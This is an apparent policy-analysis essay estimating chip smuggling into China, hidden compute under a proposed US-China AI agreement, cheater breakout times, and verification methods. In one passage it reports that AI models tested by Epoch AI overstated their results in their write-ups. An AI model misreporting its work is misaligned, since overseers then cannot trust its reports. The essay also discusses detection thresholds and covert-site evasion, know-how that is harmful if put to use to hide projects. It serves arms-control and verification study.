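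Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors specifically claim that $510 million worth of servers arrived, though Epoch infers from other passages of the indictment that at least half of the chips did. Epoch therefore discounted the total, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of diverted compute had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

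The other estimate was based on the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplied 38 to 150 sellers by about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, with wider ranges for parts of 2025. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The median was 700,000. Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on indictments.

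The two medians are reassuringly close, but the two sets of evidence probably include some of the same chips, and each method relies on a guess about how much investigators missed. In the estimate based on indictments, assuming a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as assuming an 80% rate.

Other evidence suggests that the total is the right order of magnitude. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000. Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on indictments or sellers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices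 in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling, but it also excludes chips smuggled through other countries.

The trade has continued. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September 2026 that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It traced Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the owners behind the company's $4.6 billion of imports may have ties to China.

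The university purchases and the shipments together come to about $15 million, less than 1% of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mentioned explicitly, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings are good evidence that several routes were still open, but we can't use them to judge whether Epoch's total is too high or too low.

### Whether a treaty would do better than export controls

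Smugglers moved about 3% of the world's compute into China in two years, and about 480,000 H100e, or 2.4%, in 2025 alone. Plan A's median estimate is 0.75%. If smuggling grew as fast as the world's stock of compute, 3% in 2029 would be 6 million H100e, four times the median. The AI Futures Project in effect assumes that its policies would cut the smuggling rate seen under export controls by about three-quarters.

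There are good reasons to expect a large cut. The United States now enforces its export controls mostly alone, often in countries that earn money from the trade, and Beijing has no duty to help. Under Plan A, both governments would control the supply of new chips and put inspectors in the factories. Smuggled chips also don't have to stay hidden today once they reach China. Their owners can run them in an ordinary data centre, sell them openly or list them in a university's purchasing records, which is how C4ADS found some of them. Under a treaty, these chips would be illegal everywhere, and China would have to collect them from many private owners before it could use them for a secret national project.

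Many of the diversions have also been discovered. The Plan A estimate covers only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, so a scheme that ended in a well-supported indictment would not count towards it. It is fairer to compare the estimate with only the undiscovered part of Epoch's 3%.

On the other hand, most of the known smugglers were middlemen working for profit. A government that wanted hidden chips for its own security could spend far more and would not care about the resale price. It could also take chips made at home, which never cross a border. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by rated speed. American customs records and Nvidia's customer lists would not help inspectors find Huawei's chips. They would need Huawei's production records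 from before the deal, and would have to rely on China to supply them.

Chips smuggled before a treaty could also stay hidden after it took effect. If all of the 660,000 H100e still worked in 2029 and China left them out of its declaration, they would make up 0.33% of the scenario's world stock, which is more than the covert project has in the scenario's own branch. So 1.5 million is a reasonable central estimate for China only if the inspections work about as well as planned. A government that doubts they will should also consider a case with 3% of the world's compute hidden, since smugglers have already moved that share past a weaker system.

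### If the United States cheats

Plan A is meant to give China the same assurance about American chips, but the United States would start with far more of them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That was about 14 million H100e, eight times China's total even counting smuggled chips. That figure excludes other American owners such as xAI but includes chips the five companies keep abroad.

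If ownership shares stay the same until 2029, the two countries' opportunities compare as follows:

| | China | Five US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Compute owned in 2029 | 18 million H100e | 142 million H100e |
| Compute hidden if inspectors miss 1.5% of it | 270,000 H100e | 2.1 million H100e |
| Share it must hide to keep 1.5 million H100e | 8% | 1% |

An error rate that would be tolerable in China's records would therefore be dangerous in America's. If 5% of the five companies' chips had been undeclared at the end of 2025, the United States would have had about 700,000 hidden H100e, or 40% of all the compute in China. Chinese negotiators have good reason to ask for a limit on the number of missing chips instead of a percentage, or for a stricter percentage for the United States.

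In other respects, the United States would find this advantage harder to use. Most of its compute belongs to a few listed companies whose spending investors and journalists follow closely. A large diversion would need the help of many private employees, some of whom might talk. China's government has more control over its companies and its press. But Chinese inspectors would have to rely largely on sales records from Nvidia and other American firms, just as American inspectors would have to rely on Huawei's.

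Nobody has published a range for how much compute the United States could divert that is as detailed as the AI Futures Project's range for China. Applying the Chinese range of 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute (200,000 to 2.8 million H100e) to the United States probably understates the risk, since the United States would have to hide a much smaller share of its compute to reach the top of the range.

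### Wear, replacement and growth

A hidden stock of chips shrinks unless its owner can replace those that fail. There is little public evidence on how fast this happens. One reader of *AI 2040* raised the problem with the AI Futures Project, and had the impression that most GPUs (the processors used for AI) break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the working chips failed each year, two-thirds would be gone after five years, which fits that impression. At that rate, a stock of 1.5 million H100e would fall to 490,000 in five years and 160,000 in ten. The cheater could make its chips last longer by running only some of them at a time, but this would slow its project.

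Keeping the stock at 1.5 million H100e would take 300,000 H100e of replacements a year. Smugglers brought about 159,000 into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. Getting enough replacements would therefore be possible at the recent pace of smuggling, but difficult if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory. Newer chips are more powerful, so the cheater would need fewer of them each year.

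Making replacement chips in secret would be harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert factory could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Such chips need ASML's lithography machines. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies make, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. China is trying to end its dependence on these suppliers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. It had not yet made a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. A Chinese supply chain could help a cheater even if none of it were secret, because a declared factory could report fewer chips than it made.

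A hidden stock could shrink for human reasons too. Another reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that people who know about the stock may reveal it, new leaders may decide against hiding it, and owners may be tempted to sell their chips to a buy-back programme. Intelligence agencies would also have longer to look for it.

Meanwhile the declared stock may grow, which would shrink the hidden share. The table starts with 1.5 million hidden H100e and 200 million declared, and assumes that a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year and are not replaced. It covers two cases, one where the declared stock stays the same and one where it doubles every year.

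| Years after the deal | Hidden compute left | Share if declared stock stays the same | Share if declared stock doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million H100e | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 960,000 H100e | 0.48% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 490,000 H100e | 0.25% | 0.008% |

Growth in total compute reduces the hidden share much faster than wear does. Plan A relies on this: the two countries let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, because a covert project can copy a published method but not a chip. A smaller hidden share means that the honest state has far more compute to respond with, but it doesn't make the hidden chips any less capable, and better algorithms would let them do more.

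A stricter agreement would instead raise the cheater's share. If both countries dismantled 90% of their declared chips and hidden ones survived, a cheater that started with 0.75% of the world's compute would end up with 7%. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a significant one after a long shutdown, which is its alternative, Plan S. The reader who had asked about wear replied that a world serious enough to destroy its chip factories would probably also bomb any secret project it found, and that neither government would then want to risk one.

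## Estimating how fast a cheater would advance

A government that has estimated the number of hidden chips can work out the violator's breakout time. A covert project would probably take years because it would have so few chips. An open breakout could take weeks or days, and that time gets shorter as the world builds more data centres.

### What a covert project starts with

The pace of a covert project depends on its compute, the quality of its algorithms, and how close AI was to automating AI research when the deal began. The AI Futures Project measures that closeness against two milestones: an "Automated Coder", which can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and a "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Superintelligence comes after both.

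In Plan A's cheating scenario, China hides the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. The AI Futures Project worked out how much power the site would need and how smuggled chips would get there, then calculated how fast AI research would go on that many chips. The group's Daniel Kokotajlo described this method in a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

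The project was estimated to take more than a decade, reaching the top-expert level in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. One reader asked why it would take so long when the leading labs had been roughly a year from superintelligence at the start of the pause, especially since Plan A makes nearly all AI research public. The group replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that the rest of the world has about 200 million H100e in the scenario, around half of it for AI research.

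In the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of winning, according to a passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. To win, the project must both stay hidden and advance fast enough, so a government can't use this figure as an estimate of speed alone.

### From compute to speed

The AI Futures Project also has a rule of thumb for how compute affects speed. Ten times the compute makes a software intelligence explosion about five times faster, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique published in July 2026 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought. The gain is presumably less than tenfold because researchers, human or artificial, often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. As a formula:

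change in speed = (change in compute)^0.7

Suppose the world's 100 million H100e of research compute would take one year to get from the start of the deal to superintelligence. The covert project has 0.5 million H100e, which is 200 times less. If the speed of progress scales with compute to the power of 0.7, the project would be about 40 times slower (200^0.7 ≈ 40) and would take about 40 years. This is an illustration, not a forecast. The rule describes how extra compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a project with 200 times less compute.

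The 40-year estimate also assumes that the project's algorithms never improve, but the project could copy whatever methods the legal labs publish or fail to protect. A method that gets ten times as much out of each chip is worth roughly as much as ten times the chips. One leaked method of that kind would cut the 40 years to eight, and a hundredfold gain would cut them to less than two.

Such gains would arrive gradually, so the table shows how long the covert project would need if its algorithms improved at a steady rate from the first day. It uses the same one-year baseline and assumes that every new method works as well on a small stock of chips as on a large one and that the hidden chips never wear out. The first row is the scenario's project, the second is the median estimate of what China could divert, and the third is 3% of the world's compute in 2029, the same share that Epoch AI estimates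 smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025.

| Hidden compute | No better algorithms | Tenfold gain per decade | Threefold gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million H100e | 41 years | 13 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 19 years | 8.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 million H100e | 7.1 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |

Algorithms matter more here than chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, having twelve times as many chips saves a project only about two years. The AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is close to the figures in the middle column, where progress is far slower than it has been recently. If governments could not slow algorithmic progress, the smallest project in the table would finish in under five years.

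Plan A tries to slow a covert project. Companies would get most of their improvement from larger training runs, and regulators would steer them towards methods that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training tasks, software designed for particular chips, and techniques that work only at large scale. A covert project would gain little from any of these.

It is doubtful that regulators could do this. In a discussion of the plan hosted by the AI Futures Project, one reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a new training method. In this scenario, American regulators take months to notice that the company's model has become smarter, and by then companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. At half the threefold rate, the 500,000-chip project would need about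 seven years. According to another reader, a member of the group conceded that regulation would have to do most of the slowing, because openness alone would not remove the incentive to find better methods.

A complete shutdown of AI research would stop most leaks, but the covert project could still do its own research. The AI Futures Project imagines a covert project that makes its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient by 2040. It would then be a few years from automating AI research, and perhaps a few more from superintelligence, while everyone else would have made no progress.

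The table's baseline may also overstate how much time the honest state would have. An explosion would probably start inside one lab, using only that lab's chips rather than the whole world's. The AI Futures Project has said elsewhere that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading labs had before the deal. Under the rule, the project would progress 11 times slower than those labs did. A year of a leading lab's work would take it 11 years without better algorithms, about six if algorithms improved tenfold per decade, and about three if they improved threefold per year. These are the numbers to use if "one year away" describes a single leading lab.

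### How leaks help China more than the United States

A Chinese covert project would depend more on other people's discoveries than an American one. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rival countries, one six months behind the other. The follower does its own research and also absorbs what the leader already knows, which closes about 11% of the gap each month. Initially, 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader. That share follows from the assumption that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, and nobody has measured it.

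Once the follower catches up with the leader, it has nothing left to copy, and in Gan's model its own research then runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If an agreement stopped frontier research everywhere, a Chinese cheater would therefore catch up fairly quickly but advance much more slowly after that. An American cheater would not slow down in the same way, because the leading labs already make most of their own discoveries. Under Plan A, a Chinese cheater would also slow down less, because companies would keep publishing new methods throughout the agreement.

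The United States could also hide more chips without leaving an obvious gap in its records. With 2.8 million H100e, the top of the range for diversion, a project would need 12 years by the table's arithmetic, even without better algorithms. China should therefore plan for an American breakout time shorter than the scenario's estimate for a Chinese project.

### Why a later deal is riskier

The AI Futures Project warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has started to automate AI research. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before the Automated Coder arrives. The group is fairly comfortable with that timing but thinks an earlier start would be better.

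In Gan's model, going from the Automated Coder to top-expert AI at full speed takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project. Research speeds up along the way because compute grows and because better models make better researchers, ten times better by the end. The first half of the distance therefore takes about 15 months and the second half only three, so the time a cheater needs depends heavily on where it starts.

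A deal that froze AI at the Automated Coder would leave a cheater with 18 months of work at a leading lab's speed, while a deal at the halfway point would leave three months. A covert project running 11 times slower would need roughly 16 years in the first case and less than three in the second. These figures are rough, because a hidden stock would not grow as Gan assumes a lab's does. But a later deal would clearly leave less breakout time, and a delay of little more than a year in signing could remove most of it.

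Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. If that is right, a deal in 2029 would come after the Automated Coder rather than a year before it. The estimate of more than a decade would then no longer apply, even if inspectors found as many chips as the plan expects.

### Open breakout and the compute overhang

A government that cheats openly has plenty of chips, and under Plan A its declared data centres grow enormously while the agreement is in force. Davidson argues that, because of this growth, AI would advance faster if the agreement failed than if there had never been one.

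Plan A restricts progress in algorithms from about 2030 but lets companies go on building compute. The stock grows about fivefold a year until 2033, by which time it is about 100 times larger. Growth then slows, but by 2040 the stock is another 100 times larger, or 10,000 times what it was at the start. Davidson applies the AI Futures Project's own rule to these figures:

| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
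|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | 14 hours |

The AI Futures Project accepts that the longer an agreement lasts, the less time a cheater could need to reach superintelligence. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if companies were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033, even before counting any progress made in between. Plan A would therefore give each side the ability to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down.

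The 2033 figure depends on unusually fast construction, but slower construction would only delay the problem. If the whole stock grew only 2.5-fold a year from 2030, in line with Epoch AI's figure for recent additions, it would be 16 times larger by 2033, and a one-year explosion would take seven or eight weeks instead of two. By 2040 the stock would be almost 10,000 times larger, the same as in Davidson's calculation.

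Fourteen hours is only a rough estimate, because the rule describes one tenfold step and Davidson applies it four times in a row. Engineers would still have to move data, find faults and wait for experiments that more chips cannot shorten. But even if the advance took two weeks, that would be half the one month the IAEA aims for in detecting a diversion of bomb-grade material, and governments would also have to respond in that time.

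Neither country would control all of this compute. Davidson gives the United States 80% of the world's stock before the deal and 35% by 2040, while China's share rises from 8% to 20%. Suppose the United States could have completed an explosion in one year with its original share. China, with a tenth of the compute, would have needed five years. In 2040, under the same rule, the United States would need about a day and China about a day and a half. The overhang makes both countries dangerous to each other, but China's breakout time falls much further. For the United States, that is a disadvantage of the agreement even if China never cheats, because China would be in a far better position if the deal collapsed for some other reason.

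A violator could also use banned techniques that had already been discovered. Under Plan A, companies may look for new algorithms but must publish what they find, and the member governments then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. A state that left the agreement could adopt all the banned ones almost at once. If together they made each chip ten times as productive, a two-week explosion would take about three days. MIRI's draft would leave fewer such techniques available, because it prohibits the research itself.

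Forethought adds that during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and know-how to attempt a fast explosion. A government that feared any one of them might be tempted to go first. Davidson therefore leans towards holding back hardware and letting software improve slowly, though without much confidence that this would be safer.

### A shorter clock within two years

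The breakout time could shrink well before 2033. In Gan's model, both countries stop advancing, and then the follower secretly restarts its whole national programme. It needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheats on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two. The time falls because the follower's compute keeps growing during the wait, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months.

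The times are shorter still when the countries are more evenly matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months at the start, 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two. Plan A would bring China's compute much closer to America's, so these figures may describe its later years better than those for a weak follower do.

Reaching the leader's frozen level is a modest goal, since the leader is already there. It is a reasonable definition of breakout for a country worried about losing its lead, but a cheater at that level would still be only part of the way to superintelligence, which may be what another country fears.

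### How much compute really matters

Gan uses a weaker rule than the AI Futures Project. Four times the research compute only doubles the pace, so ten times the compute makes research about 3.2 times faster, not five. The choice between these rules has opposite effects on the two ways of cheating:

| Case (one year at baseline speed) | Ten times the compute, 5 times the speed | Ten times the compute, 3.2 times the speed |
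|---|---|---|
| Covert project with 200 times less compute | 41 years | 14 years |
| Covert project with 30 times less compute | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| Open breakout with 100 times more compute | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Open breakout with 10,000 times more compute | 14 hours | 3.7 days |

If compute matters less to AI progress, a covert project suffers less from its shortage of chips, and an open breakout gains less from its surplus. No single assumption about the effect of compute is therefore cautious in both cases. A government would do better to assume a weaker effect when estimating the threat from hidden chips and a stronger one for declared data centres, and then check whether the agreement still leaves enough time to respond.

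### What the evidence from 2026 suggests

These calculations all assume that AI can take over AI research. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested an important part of this assumption in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had done.

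This suggests that a cheater in October 2026 could not have handed its research over to those models. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. Epoch's test is also demanding. AI that could not invent a major method might still speed up a covert project a great deal by writing its code and running its experiments.

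OpenAI's internal results suggest faster progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Based on the usual relationship between compute and loss, the decline should have slowed. OpenAI thinks AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

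The cause of this acceleration matters as much as its size to a government estimating breakout time. Gains from larger training runs would not help a project on hidden chips, but gains from better methods would if the methods leaked. The METR employee quoted earlier thought efficiency gains explained a large part of the recent acceleration. If so, a threefold gain per year may be too low an estimate. At tenfold per year, the 500,000-chip project would need 2.6 years instead of 4.5.

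Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its own progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

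The two accounts may be compatible if AI became much more useful within those weeks, or if it contributed a lot without yet raising the overall pace. Either way, outsiders cannot tell from the company's statements how close it is to automating its research. A government judging a rival's labs would know even less, and the breakout time of a late deal depends mostly on how close those labs are to automating their research.

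### Could a breakthrough replace the missing chips?

Some critics think the calculation relies too heavily on compute. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion expects researchers to find a learning algorithm so efficient that it could make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader of the plan cited an estimate that a human brain performs about a million billion operations per second. If a brain can learn what it does with so little computation, a machine might too. A single H100 is rated at about twice that speed for 8-bit arithmetic, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would match a million brains in raw operations.

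The same worry applies to hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that unconventional chips, which use physical processes to calculate, could be at least a million times more efficient and begin to spread between 2030 and 2035. If that happened, inspectors would learn very little from counting H100s. The prediction depends on scaling up laboratory examples, which often fails, but an agreement meant to last until 2040 would have to allow for that possibility.

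The AI Futures Project replies that sudden advances that need far less compute than the leading labs use have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and the group sees no reason Plan A would make a discovery more likely. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A covert project with 200 times fewer chips would need between two and three discoveries of that size to make up the difference, and the legal labs would have to miss them all.

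This argument is good for the near future but weaker for the late 2030s. By then Plan A would have produced vast numbers of AI systems as capable as top human experts, and they might find things that people had missed. The group expects to monitor how people use those systems, which would make it hard for a covert project to use them undetected. The project would then have to rely on whatever copies it could run on its own chips.

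Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a different reply. He argued that if a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years on a tiny amount of compute, the leading labs could do it in a few months, so anyone who fears small secret projects should fear the present race even more. This is a strong reason to prefer an agreement to none, but it is less reassuring to a state that has already signed, because its own labs are obeying the ceiling while the cheater works.

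### Could a shortage of compute prevent an explosion?

Other sceptics think compute matters so much that no software intelligence explosion will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out their case. AI researchers, however clever, would run short of chips for experiments, and making more would require building factories, which takes time. AI would get a little better, help automate a little more of the economy, including chip-making, and use the new chips to improve again. This process could take decades.

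In its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project argued that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. About half of the growth in AI since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI progress could speed itself up. Each improvement makes the automated researchers more productive, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. If productivity rises faster than difficulty, progress accelerates. They think the evidence suggests this could happen, but past progress came from human researchers with growing supplies of compute, so it is an uncertain guide to what AI researchers could do with a fixed supply.

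If the sceptics are right, a covert project is much less of a threat. Suppose research speed rose and fell in exact proportion to compute. A project with 1/200th as many chips would need 200 years to do one year's work, unless better algorithms leaked to it. But under the same assumption, an open breakout with 100 times as much compute would finish a year's work in less than four days.

Forethought adds that if only a lack of compute is preventing an intelligence explosion, an agreement that lets compute grow ten-thousandfold could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed. A government persuaded by the sceptics would therefore have less reason to hunt for the last hidden chips and more reason to limit how many declared chips each country may build.

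## Estimating how long cheating would go undetected

A covert project may take years, but that helps the other side only if it discovers the project early enough to respond. A government therefore also has to estimate how long the project would stay hidden.

### When a violation counts as detected

Detection happens in stages. First, a signal appears, such as a chip shipment that never arrives. Analysts then come to believe that it indicates cheating, and leaders later accept it as proof. The detection lag ends only when leaders are convinced, because analysts' suspicion alone does not slow the violator.

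Suspicion of cheating can come years before confirmation. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Within a year, American intelligence agencies suspected an illegal weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The argument went on until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role only in 1992.

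Two governments can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. In 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs taken inside a building in eastern Syria. American agencies had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. George W. Bush therefore declined to attack. Israel's leaders thought the evidence was good enough and bombed the reactor that September.

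Evidence about AI may be even easier to dispute. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar stations can show that missiles are in the air. The critic asked readers to imagine learning of a launch instead from a panel of experts known for disagreeing with each other. Delays inside governments add more time. In the case imagined by the AI Futures Project's reader, where an Indian company's model has quietly become smarter, a month passes before a report suggests the new method may be dangerous, and another before the American regulator calls the president, who is busy with a war.

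A two-month lag would matter little if a covert project needed ten years. In an open breakout, monitors in the declared data centres might raise the alarm within days, so debate would account for almost all of the lag. If the breakout took two weeks, as Forethought calculated for 2033, even a short debate could use up the whole warning margin.

Governments could shorten the debate by agreeing in advance on what counts as proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a violation. Leaders would then have to agree only that the state had refused.

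### What each kind of evidence can show

Chip accounting compares the chips that factories have made with the chips that inspectors can find. It works better for new chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI, for example, found documents and news reports for less than half of the chips it estimates were smuggled. Accounting can also be slow, since some of the shipments that C4ADS reported in September 2026 dated from 2023. It can show that chips are missing, but not where they are or how they are being used.

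Satellites can find large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100e gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed all four below that. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection threshold rests on this one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

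Electricity records can confirm a suspicion of cheating. The 500,000 H100e in Plan A's covert project would need around 650 megawatts, based on the power figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. That is about the output of a fair-sized power station, though newer chips would need less power for the same compute. A steady load that large is conspicuous on a public grid, but a smaller one could also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. Grid records also leave out electricity a site generates itself, which is presumably why the scenario puts its project beneath a hydroelectric dam.

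Inspectors can check a suspicious building only after someone has identified it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no member has used this right. A similar clause in an AI agreement would shorten the detection lag only if governments were willing to invoke it on incomplete evidence.

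Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most effective means of finding covert projects. Neither depends on new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as feasible within a year. A person inside a project can also explain its purpose, which a satellite image rarely shows. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme is one model for encouraging such people to come forward. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an AI agreement, Scher suggests adding asylum for the whistleblower's family.

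### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. They drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and considered only AI work that runs thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
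| Network taps | Devices record the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure total use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately, with protection | Results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
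| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues find a plausible solution to every practical problem they identify, and conclude that states could eventually become confident in a system with all six layers. They are much less confident about the present, because a determined state could probably get around the three hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon, though nobody knows how much.

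In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their judgement is more robust than most because it allows for developers training large models across many small sites and for algorithms improving quickly. They also think that monitoring without the other side's cooperation would reveal only its broad activities, such as how much it was investing in chips and power.

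Plan A's planners expect to develop the verification technology in one to two years, according to the news summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the five-year estimate is right instead, and serious work began in December 2026, the tools would be ready at the end of 2031, nearly two years after Plan A's restrictions take effect. The work has barely begun. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the US government set up research programmes on verification, build a fully verifiable data centre, and develop ways to monitor foreign compute unilaterally.

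The hardware layers also work mainly at declared sites. A sensor on a registered chip gives no direct information about an unregistered one, so detecting a hidden data centre would depend mainly on the three layers that rely on people. These layers are less independent than they seem, because whistleblowers, spies' informants and interviewees are all insiders who must be willing to talk. A state that keeps its staff loyal and isolated therefore weakens all three at once.

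### A simple model of staying hidden

Suppose that a covert project runs the same risk of detection at every moment, at a rate of 0.3 a year. The probability that it is still hidden after t years is:

probability of staying hidden = e^(−0.3t)

This gives a 26% chance of detection in the first year, and the same chance in each later year if the project has survived until then. It has a 22% chance of lasting five years and a 5% chance of lasting ten. The rate is only an example, and the result is very sensitive to it:

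| Detection rate per year | Hidden after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Even chance of detection by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 61% | 37% | 6.9 years |
| 0.3 | 55% | 22% | 5% | 2.3 years |
| 0.6 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% | 1.2 years |

If the layers of detection are independent, their rates can be added. Intelligence might contribute 0.15 per year, whistleblowers 0.10 and chip accounting 0.05, for a total of 0.3. If the intelligence agencies lost their sources, the total would fall to 0.15 and the chance of cheating staying hidden for five years would rise from 22% to 47%. If one kind of failure can disable several layers together, the chance of staying hidden is higher than this calculation gives.

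The rate also rises with the number of people who understand the project. Suppose each of them has a one-in-5,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. With 500 people the rate is 0.1 a year, with 1,500 it is 0.3, and with 5,000 it is 1.0, which leaves less than a 1% chance of the project staying secret for five years. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) makes a similar argument about a secret training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would need to visit each site, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that all of them would keep quiet.

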